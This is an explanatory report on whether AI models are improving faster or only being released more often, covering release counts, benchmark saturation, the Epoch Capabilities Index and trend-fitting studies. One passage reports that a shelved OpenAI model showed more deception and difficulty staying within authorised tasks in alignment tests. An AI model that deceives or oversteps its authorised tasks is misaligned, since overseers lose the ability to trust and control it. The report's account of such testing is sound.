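# Are AI models improving faster, or only being released more often?

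## What does it mean to say that AI is moving faster?

The pace of AI progress is how quickly AI models become able to do more, such as answering harder questions, writing longer programs, and finishing more of a day's work without help. People who say that AI is moving faster may mean that companies release new models more often, or that the best model improves more in a year than it used to. The first can happen without the second. For example, if a company splits what used to be one large yearly improvement into twelve monthly releases, it releases models more often, but its best model improves no faster.

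Some observers believe both are happening. In *The twilight of the chatbots* (One Useful Thing, June 2026), Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, reports that the leading American companies are releasing better models more quickly than ever. He separately claims that the gains in capability are accelerating. Testing that second claim requires some background on how developers make and release models, and how anyone measures what the models can do.

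### How developers train a model

Systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini run on neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

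Post-training then refines the base model. Its most important method for the question of pace is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Human raters can supply the reward, but for some tasks a short program can do it. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Training samples many answers to many questions, adjusts the model's weights to make correct answers more likely, and repeats, sometimes for thousands of passes over the same problems.

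This method produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first successful ones were OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Working at length uses more computing power for each question.

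According to the same survey, earlier improvements came mostly from larger pretraining runs, but those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used. Developers can repeat post-training without repeating pretraining, so they can build several improved models in succession from one expensive base model.

### What counts as a release

A release makes a model available to people outside the company that trained it, either as weights that anyone can download or as a service that runs on the company's own computers. Release cadence is the number of models released in a given period. That number depends on the counting rule, because a release can be a model built on a new base, a point update to an existing model, or a smaller or larger member of a model family.

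The number of releases depends on whether we count product names or models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) announces a point update from version 5.1 under two product names. Anthropic states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards against biological and cyber misuse added to Fable, so the update counts as two releases by name but one by model. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, poses the opposite problem because its single name covers a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request, as Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes.

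A model's place in its family also doesn't settle whether it advances the frontier, the best capability that any model has reached so far. Claude Opus 5 costs less to run than Claude Fable 5 but does better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a summer 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch. The public frontier includes only models that outsiders can use, while the internal frontier also includes models that companies have not released. In 2025, one such unreleased model, an experimental one at OpenAI, solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

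### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that different models can be compared. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 44% on it and GPT-4 scored 86%, which left later models at most 14 points to gain. A *New Scientist* article observed that on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributed the smaller gains to this lack of room.

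Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest level that models reach in practice. If the scores are close together but not near that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model may still spread them out again.

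To measure this, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 benchmarks by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Their index is *S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the result of that division. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than its uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high.

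That share of about half is a rough figure. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, their index is 0.78, but counting all 10,000 questions would lower it almost to zero. When they used the full question counts for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, though their order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

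When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, developers create harder ones, so there is often no benchmark that usefully compares models released several years apart. Combined indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, are meant to make these models comparable by estimating one score for each from many overlapping benchmarks.

### Releases, records and gains

Three quantities now need separate names. Releases per year is a count of everything that companies publish. Record models per year counts only the models that score higher than every earlier model on a stated measure. The rate of capability growth is the number of points by which the frontier rises in a year on that measure. If step size means the gain of one record model over the previous one, then:

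rate of capability growth = record models per year × average step size

The frontier's total gain over a year equals the number of steps in that year multiplied by their average size. The example below uses invented numbers for four laboratories.

| Laboratory | Releases per year | Record models per year | Average step (points) | Growth (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
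| B | 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 2 | 24 |

A and B grow equally fast, although B sets twelve records for every one of A's. C releases the most models but gains no more than A or B, because 26 of its 30 models set no record. D follows the same schedule as B but grows twice as fast. The rate of improvement therefore can't be calculated from the number of releases or records without also measuring how large each improvement is.

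Even a correct measurement of the public frontier can mislead when laboratories change how often they release models. Suppose a laboratory's internal capability rises by one point a month. If it releases once a year, its newest public model trails its internal capability by six points on average, but if it releases monthly, the average gap is half a point. In the year it switches from yearly to monthly releases, the public frontier catches up by more than five points, and a chart shows a burst of progress that didn't happen inside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by repeating its analysis with straight lines between successive record models instead of a flat line that jumps at each release, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

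Straight lines do not remove every such effect. *Obsolete* reports that ChatGPT, in late 2022, ran on technology that was already nearly a year old, but that after GPT-4, competing companies began releasing models almost as soon as they trained them. If the delay between training and release shrinks from twelve months to nothing over two years, the public sees three years of gains in those two years.

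### Rankings and rulers

The identity holds only if a step has a size, and on a ranking scale it doesn't. The finishing order of a race is a ranking scale because it shows who beat whom but not by how much. The runners' times form an interval scale, where one unit means the same amount everywhere, so gaps at different levels can be compared.

Suppose that four record models, one a year, score 10, 20, 30 and 40. Growth looks steady. If we relabel the scores as 10, 20, 40 and 80, growth accelerates, and if we relabel them as 10, 20, 27 and 32, it slows down. All three versions keep the models in the same order, so if the original scores establish only that order, the data give no reason to prefer one version over another. Counting places in the order doesn't solve the problem, because every record then moves the frontier up by one place, and laboratory B would appear to improve twelve times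 as fast as laboratory A.

Benchmark percentages tell us more than a ranking does, but equal gains in score don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says a rise from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than one from 50% to 55%. Both are gains of five points, but the first halves a model's errors while the second removes a tenth of them.

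For real models too, the choice of measure affects whether progress seems to have slowed down, held steady or sped up sharply. On MMLU, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 42 points, and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had to be much smaller. Another measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's horizon is 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's is 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The interval between models also shrank, from 34 months to 29, so the horizon doubled about every six and a half months in the earlier period and about every six in the later one, which is close to a constant pace. Measured in minutes instead of doublings, the later increase is about 25 times as large as the earlier one.

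### Why the answer matters, and three positions on it

Forecasts of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it) and of warning time (the time between the first visible sign that a dangerous capability is near and its arrival) both start from a rate of growth. If a dangerous capability lies 24 points above today's frontier, it arrives in two years at 12 points a year and in one year at 24 points a year. Releasing models more often, with a smaller gain in each, doesn't change that date, so a forecast that confuses release frequency with growth rate can be badly wrong. Mollick (2026), in a post on X, argued that releases should become more frequent if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, and that this appears to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be so, but releases would also become more frequent if those companies were spreading the same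 growth over more models.

One view is that AI capabilities are growing faster than before. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several trend curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Those three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The speed-up may therefore be real without extending to everything people want from AI.

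Others think progress has been steady but is now spread over smaller, more frequent releases. When GPT-5 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that progress had felt slower "because model releases are so frequent and each individual step is smaller", but that many small steps still added up to a large change. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* likewise judged that the model was no leap beyond its recent rivals and that nobody should have expected one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, while the models that have led since February 2024 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, with smaller jumps between them. Smaller jumps mean steady growth only if their size has shrunk in proportion to the increase in their frequency. If jumps were half as large but came three times as often, growth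 would be one and a half times as fast.

Sceptics argue that no existing scale can settle whether AI is improving faster. Epoch AI itself concedes that there is no single, objective measure of long-term improvement. Sceptics add that agreement between measures may prove little, because test designers introduced many new reasoning tests at about the time reasoning models appeared, and a change in the tests could change the slope of several trend lines at once. Their objection is weaker when a scale measures something worth knowing for its own sake. For example, an employer who wants to know how many hours of paid work a model can take over doesn't need to convert those hours into units of capability.

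## How much more often do models, papers and benchmark records appear, and why?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together released more than three times as many models in 2025 as in 2023. The number of releases across the whole field rose steeply, barely changed or fell over the same period, depending on which models we count.

The broadest count covers Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that yearly uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. The report also counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI picks by hand because they advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. That count fell from 119 to 95. Part of the fall may be temporary, because citations take time to build up and Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database.

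The most useful list for the frontier is Epoch AI's table of model release dates and scores, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last five rows below come from counting its entries. A launch day is a date on which a company released at least one scored model.

| What is counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to Hugging Face | about 320,000 | about 750,000 | about 1.2 million | – |
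| Notable models | 119 | 98 | 95 | – |
| All models scored on the ECI | 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| Scored models from OpenAI / Google / Anthropic | 4 / 4 / 3 | 10 / 9 / 6 | 17 / 13 / 7 | 11 / 7 / 7 |
| Scored models from those three together | 11 | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Launch days of those three together | 8 | 18 | 28 | 19 |
| Models that set an ECI record | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

If the pace of early 2026 continued all year, Epoch AI's table would gain about 94 models, compared with 60 in 2025. OpenAI would have about 18, almost the same as in 2025. Google's count would fall slightly to about 11, and Anthropic's would rise from 7 to about 11. There would be six or seven record models, as in 2024 and 2025, so records on this index have not become more frequent since 2024.

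The table is incomplete. For example, it omits the first Claude, from March 2023, though it includes many small open models from that year. It also dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024. Because there are only four OpenAI models in 2023, moving one to another year noticeably changes the growth rate.

Private trackers report steeper growth. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counts 8 flagship models from seven laboratories in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. These lists are hard to check, and their counting rules can reverse a comparison between companies. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out point releases and counts 13 models from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI between the start of 2023 and June 2026. Epoch AI's table has 21 from Anthropic and 39 from OpenAI over the same period. SwiftAlerts also states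 that Meta released no frontier model after April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark with a date of April 8, 2026.

### Why companies release more often

Much of the increase comes from point updates, which improve a model between generations. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026, a new version about every seven weeks. Over almost the same months, Anthropic took Claude Opus from 4.5 to 5 in five releases. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) describes Opus 4.7 as a step between Opus 4.6 and the Mythos Preview model.

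Some updates don't change the product's name. Seven of Google's 13 models for 2025 are dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. If we count each name only once, when it first appears, Google's total for the year falls to 7. Updates also don't always improve a model. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 143.0 on the ECI, compared with 144.6 for the March version, a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores.

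Companies also release each generation in several sizes, so customers can choose a cheaper or faster model. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna, with ECI scores of 161, 159 and 156. Alibaba released six sizes of one programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in September 2024, and those six make up almost a tenth of Epoch AI's entries for that year. These extra sizes raise the total number of models, but they explain little of its growth at the three largest companies taken together. Google already offered PaLM 2 in three sizes in 2023, and the three companies together have averaged about 1.3 or 1.4 scored models per launch day in every year since. OpenAI's average, however, rose from 1.3 to 1.8.

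The number of developers in Epoch AI's table fell from at least 16 in 2023 to 10 in 2025, then rose to 13 in 2026. Many of the 2023 developers, such as Databricks and Stability AI, no longer appear, while newer companies such as xAI and Moonshot do. Companies outside the top three account for most of the rise in scored models since 2025. They released 23 in all of 2025 and 33 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, nine of them from Alibaba. Some of this rise could come from Epoch AI testing more models.

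Repeated post-training also adds releases, as DeepSeek's models show. The company built V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), an updated V3 (March) and an updated R1 (May) on a single base. Epoch AI's table lists them as four models, with scores of 133, 140, 137 and 142. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored more than six points higher, so extra releases from an existing base can bring real gains. It is difficult to establish how common this is at the largest American companies because, as Stanford HAI reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models, the amount of training data or the length of training.

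Competition also affects when models are released. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits Gemini 3 with setting off this series of releases. Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) reports that the supposedly best model changed five times among those companies in this period, though Willison admits judging mostly on "vibes". Training takes weeks or months, so Anthropic can't have built Opus 4.5 in response to Gemini 3. If rivalry influenced that launch, it probably changed the release date of a model that was almost ready. OpenAI and Anthropic also launched models on the same day twice, on August 5, 2025 and February 5, 2026.

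If AI now helps these companies build its successors, as Mollick suggests, that would also speed up releases. SwiftAlerts tried to test this and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up the most, but conceded that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

### Release dates that depend on other decisions

Two events in 2026 show that a release date can move for reasons other than what a model can do. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. In its October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare described this episode and reported that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

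The order came three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, which then had the highest score in Epoch AI's table. The previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, dates from April 23. The gap is 47 days if we use Fable 5's original release date and 69 days if we use July 1, when Anthropic's withdrawn models returned. Using the later date lengthens the gap by almost half, although the model's abilities did not change.

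In the other case, the company itself made the decision. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model fell short of the company's standards, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. A chart of public models therefore goes straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, with one fewer release and probably a larger step between the two. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

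### More papers, but how much more research?

Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, only 6.3% more than in 2023. More recent figures come from arXiv, an online archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

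AI papers grew even faster. 闻 (2026), in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Gault (2026) applies the sixfold figure to computer science as a whole. That can't be right if computer science already supplied more than a third of submissions in 2024, because six times that many would exceed the total for September 2026.

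On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, and a rejected paper still counts toward the limit. Its managers describe the limit as a stopgap while they improve how they screen papers. They complain of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Splitting a study this way increases the number of papers without adding any findings.

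The cap did not reduce the total at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found a record 42,152 submissions in October. But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1%.

Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI writing tools add to output. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the result. They then compared each author's output before and after their first flagged abstract, with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts as a control group. AI use was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on a biology archive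 and 60% more on a social science archive.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this method can show an increase even if AI has no effect. By definition, an author has no flagged papers in the month before the first flag. Months with few papers are the most likely to have none flagged, so the method compares later output with an unusually quiet month. If the software flags a share *p* of papers at random, the false increase is −ln(1 − *p*) on a logarithmic scale. When *p* is 14.7%, the rate for the software's looser setting, the false increase is 0.16, or about 17% more papers.

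Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem exists but is too small to explain their result. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023 and found that those authors' output rose by 17% or 25% between early 2022 and early 2024, depending on how strict the software was. They found no rise when they applied the same procedure to data from before ChatGPT. Another comparison, designed to underestimate the effect, gave about 7%. None of these figures proves that AI caused the increase, because authors who were about to publish more may also have been quicker to adopt it. Even the largest increase is far less than a doubling, although the data end before reasoning models appeared.

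It is harder to say whether findings have increased as fast as papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers without signs of AI writing, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Some words changed sharply in frequency ("delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell), but most trends in structure, vocabulary and range of topics continued as before. Neither study counts discoveries, so neither can show that research has grown more slowly than the number of papers. But if AI has made papers easier to write, a rise in their number is weaker evidence of more research than it used to be.

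### How long benchmarks last

Adding benchmarks increases the number of benchmark records. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the group began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and another 13 soon afterwards. If each of these 22 benchmarks produced four new best scores a year, there would be 88 more records a year, even if no model improved faster.

How long a benchmark lasts before it saturates seems closer to a measure of speed, and some recent benchmarks have saturated very quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of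 AI mathematics has fallen!* The top score had risen more than 90 points in 14 months, whereas MMLU scores rose less than half as much in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

A short lifetime can mean that models improved quickly, but it can also mean that the test covered a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose that a benchmark's problems are spread evenly over a range of difficulty, and that a model solves every problem below its own level of ability. Then:

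lifetime of the benchmark = range of difficulty ÷ rate of capability growth

If the problems span 30 points and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, the benchmark lasts two years. It would last one year if the frontier rose by 30 points a year or if the problems spanned only 15 points. We can't tell from the lifetime alone which of these happened.

Tier 4 could well be narrow in this sense. It was designed to contain problems that the models of 2025 could not solve, so it leaves out the easy and medium ones that would have given a wider spread. If most of the problems need similar abilities, a model that can solve a few of them is already close to solving the rest, and a moderate improvement raises its score from near 5% to near 100%. MMLU, by contrast, mixes questions from school level to professional level, so models of very different ability scored somewhere in the middle.

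How soon a benchmark saturates also depends on its starting score. In June 2026, Epoch AI launched MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild real programs from scratch, and within weeks the best model's score was 56%. MirrorCode may therefore saturate sooner than a test that starts at 5%, even if models improve at the same rate on both. Combined indices such as the ECI try to distinguish faster progress from tests that leave less room for improvement by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability.

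## What does a combined benchmark index measure, and what does its trend show?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and no model needs a score on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which adapts a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

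### How the index turns scores into one scale

The index rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as *C*, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, with scores approaching 100% for more capable models and 0% for less capable ones.

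Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. To fit both scores with one capability number, the index must place OTIS Mock AIME's difficulty below that number and FrontierMath's above it.

The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty level. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains that the slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

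| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to rise from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If the top score on the combined index rises by 14 points a year, the best models take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but 11 months on ARC-AGI.

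A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better. The current version produces a range of plausible values for each model. The published ECI is the average of that range, and Epoch AI reports a 90% interval around it. A model receives an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about how capable it is.

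### A small example

Suppose that three models have taken two tests, with these invented results:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | not tested | 73% |

P and R have no test in common, but Q links them. Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1. Turning the equation round gives the distance between a model and a test:

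C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

A score of 50% gives a distance of 0, 88% gives about 2, 27% gives about −1 and 73% gives about 1. If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0, P's capability is 0 and Q's is 2. Q is 1 unit below the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. R is 1 unit above the hard test, so R's capability is 4.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If P were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Q were GPT-5, we would multiply every capability by 10 and add 130, which would put R at 170.

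The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test's slope is 2, Q is only half a unit below the test's difficulty and R is half a unit above it. R's estimated capability then falls from 4 to 3, or from 170 to 160 on the published scale, which halves R's lead over Q. Three models are too few to determine which slope is right, but the slope can be estimated with more models that have taken both tests. For example, if the gap between two models is twice as large on the hard test as on the easy one, in the units of the equation above, then the hard test's slope is twice as large.

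### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the equation, a ten-point rise always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (its score divided by the share it gets wrong) by the same factor. That factor differs between benchmarks and is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the ECI, for example, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon.

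The index also averages out a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than their index values predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. On most benchmarks with plenty of data, though, a model's single index value predicted its scores well.

Scores also change as new results come in, because each update re-estimates every model. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 it was slightly behind. A gap of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but a trend over several years covers a much larger range of scores.

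### The first signs of a bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of improvement had changed by fitting two joined straight lines to the scores of the record-setting models. The lines fit best when they met in April 2024, with the second rising 1.95 times as fast as the first. On the published scale, the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 16.

That result is weaker than it looks. When the team ran the procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the procedure as a prompt for further investigation. The acceleration in the real data also fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

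Epoch AI repeated the analysis with models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found a similar speed-up, from 8.3 points a year before April 2024 to 15.5 afterwards. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. Two trend lines fit the data better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled sets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

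### The April 2026 study

A bent line will nearly always fit past data better than a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow random bumps. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore asked which curve best predicts models that it hasn't yet seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of the 50% time horizon from METR, a research group that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own
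- a mathematics index, built from the results on individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built in a similar way from version 2 of WeirdML

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *y* is capability and *t* is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | How the rate of growth behaves |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate straight line for reasoning models and for others | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
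| Bent line | One straight line, or two that change at a breakpoint | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

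Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to only the earliest models and comparing its predictions with all the later ones. It then added the next model to the fitting set and repeated the process until no models were left to add. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The group chose its main measure in advance: the average error over the six months after the fitted data. To check how robust the results were, it removed one model or one block of days at a time and saw whether a different curve then performed best.

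Release cadence could distort such a test in two ways. A period with many releases contributes more data points, so it counts for more. A frontier that jumps at each release also looks different when the same gain arrives in several small jumps. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- record models only
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
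- a daily score that rises in a straight line from each record model to the next

The last of these bears most directly on release frequency. A laboratory that gains 12 points in one yearly release follows the same interpolated path as one that gains one point a month for 12 months. Extra releases don't affect the trend unless they change how fast the frontier rises between the same two dates.

The main conclusions held in all four versions. The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, while a single straight line did best on WeirdML.

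Smaller steps alone therefore can't explain the bend in the first three measures. The shape of the growth is less clear. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise rate. The test may also favour the reasoning split a little, since Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important, and nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn that dividing line.

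### Two lines, 14 points and 6 points a year

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis. Reasoning models that set a record for their group had advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. A straight line fits the reasoning models' scores well from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The line for reasoning models also starts higher. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, that line was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. It helps to explain why the earlier analyses placed the bend in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Those analyses used two lines that had to meet, so the fit could only approximate a jump by starting the steeper line early.

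The figure of 14 points a year is fairly reliable. Even if we ignore o1-mini and measure from o1 in December 2024 to Fable 5, the frontier gained 19.8 points in just under 18 months, or 13.4 points a year.

The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, the first model on the slower line, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record model, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 126.5. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, non-reasoning models gained 11 points in a year. If we leave out GPT-4 and fit a line to the other nine models in Epoch AI's table, the slower rate rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models then improve about a third faster than non-reasoning models, instead of more than twice as fast.

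It is reasonable to keep GPT-4 in the data because it was the best public model for most of that year, but including it affects how to interpret the speed-up. Growth may have more than doubled because of reasoning models. Alternatively, the public frontier may have barely risen for a year while competitors caught up with GPT-4, then risen quickly even before reasoning models appeared, and somewhat faster afterwards. Interpolating between record models doesn't show which explanation is right, because a nearly flat year stays nearly flat. Data from before GPT-4 support a slow earlier rate of about 8 points a year, but those scores are much less certain. For example, GPT-3.5's score has a 90% interval from 104 to 122.

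The division into two groups is also imperfect because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which leaves no comparison group after February 2025. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per question around the same time. The two lines show that the pace differed between the groups, but not how much each of these changes contributed.

### Could the tests themselves have caused the bend?

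Sceptics accept that newer models do better on the benchmarks, but dispute whether a steeper line on the index means that capability is growing faster. Epoch AI holds that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress, although the slope has no meaning by itself.

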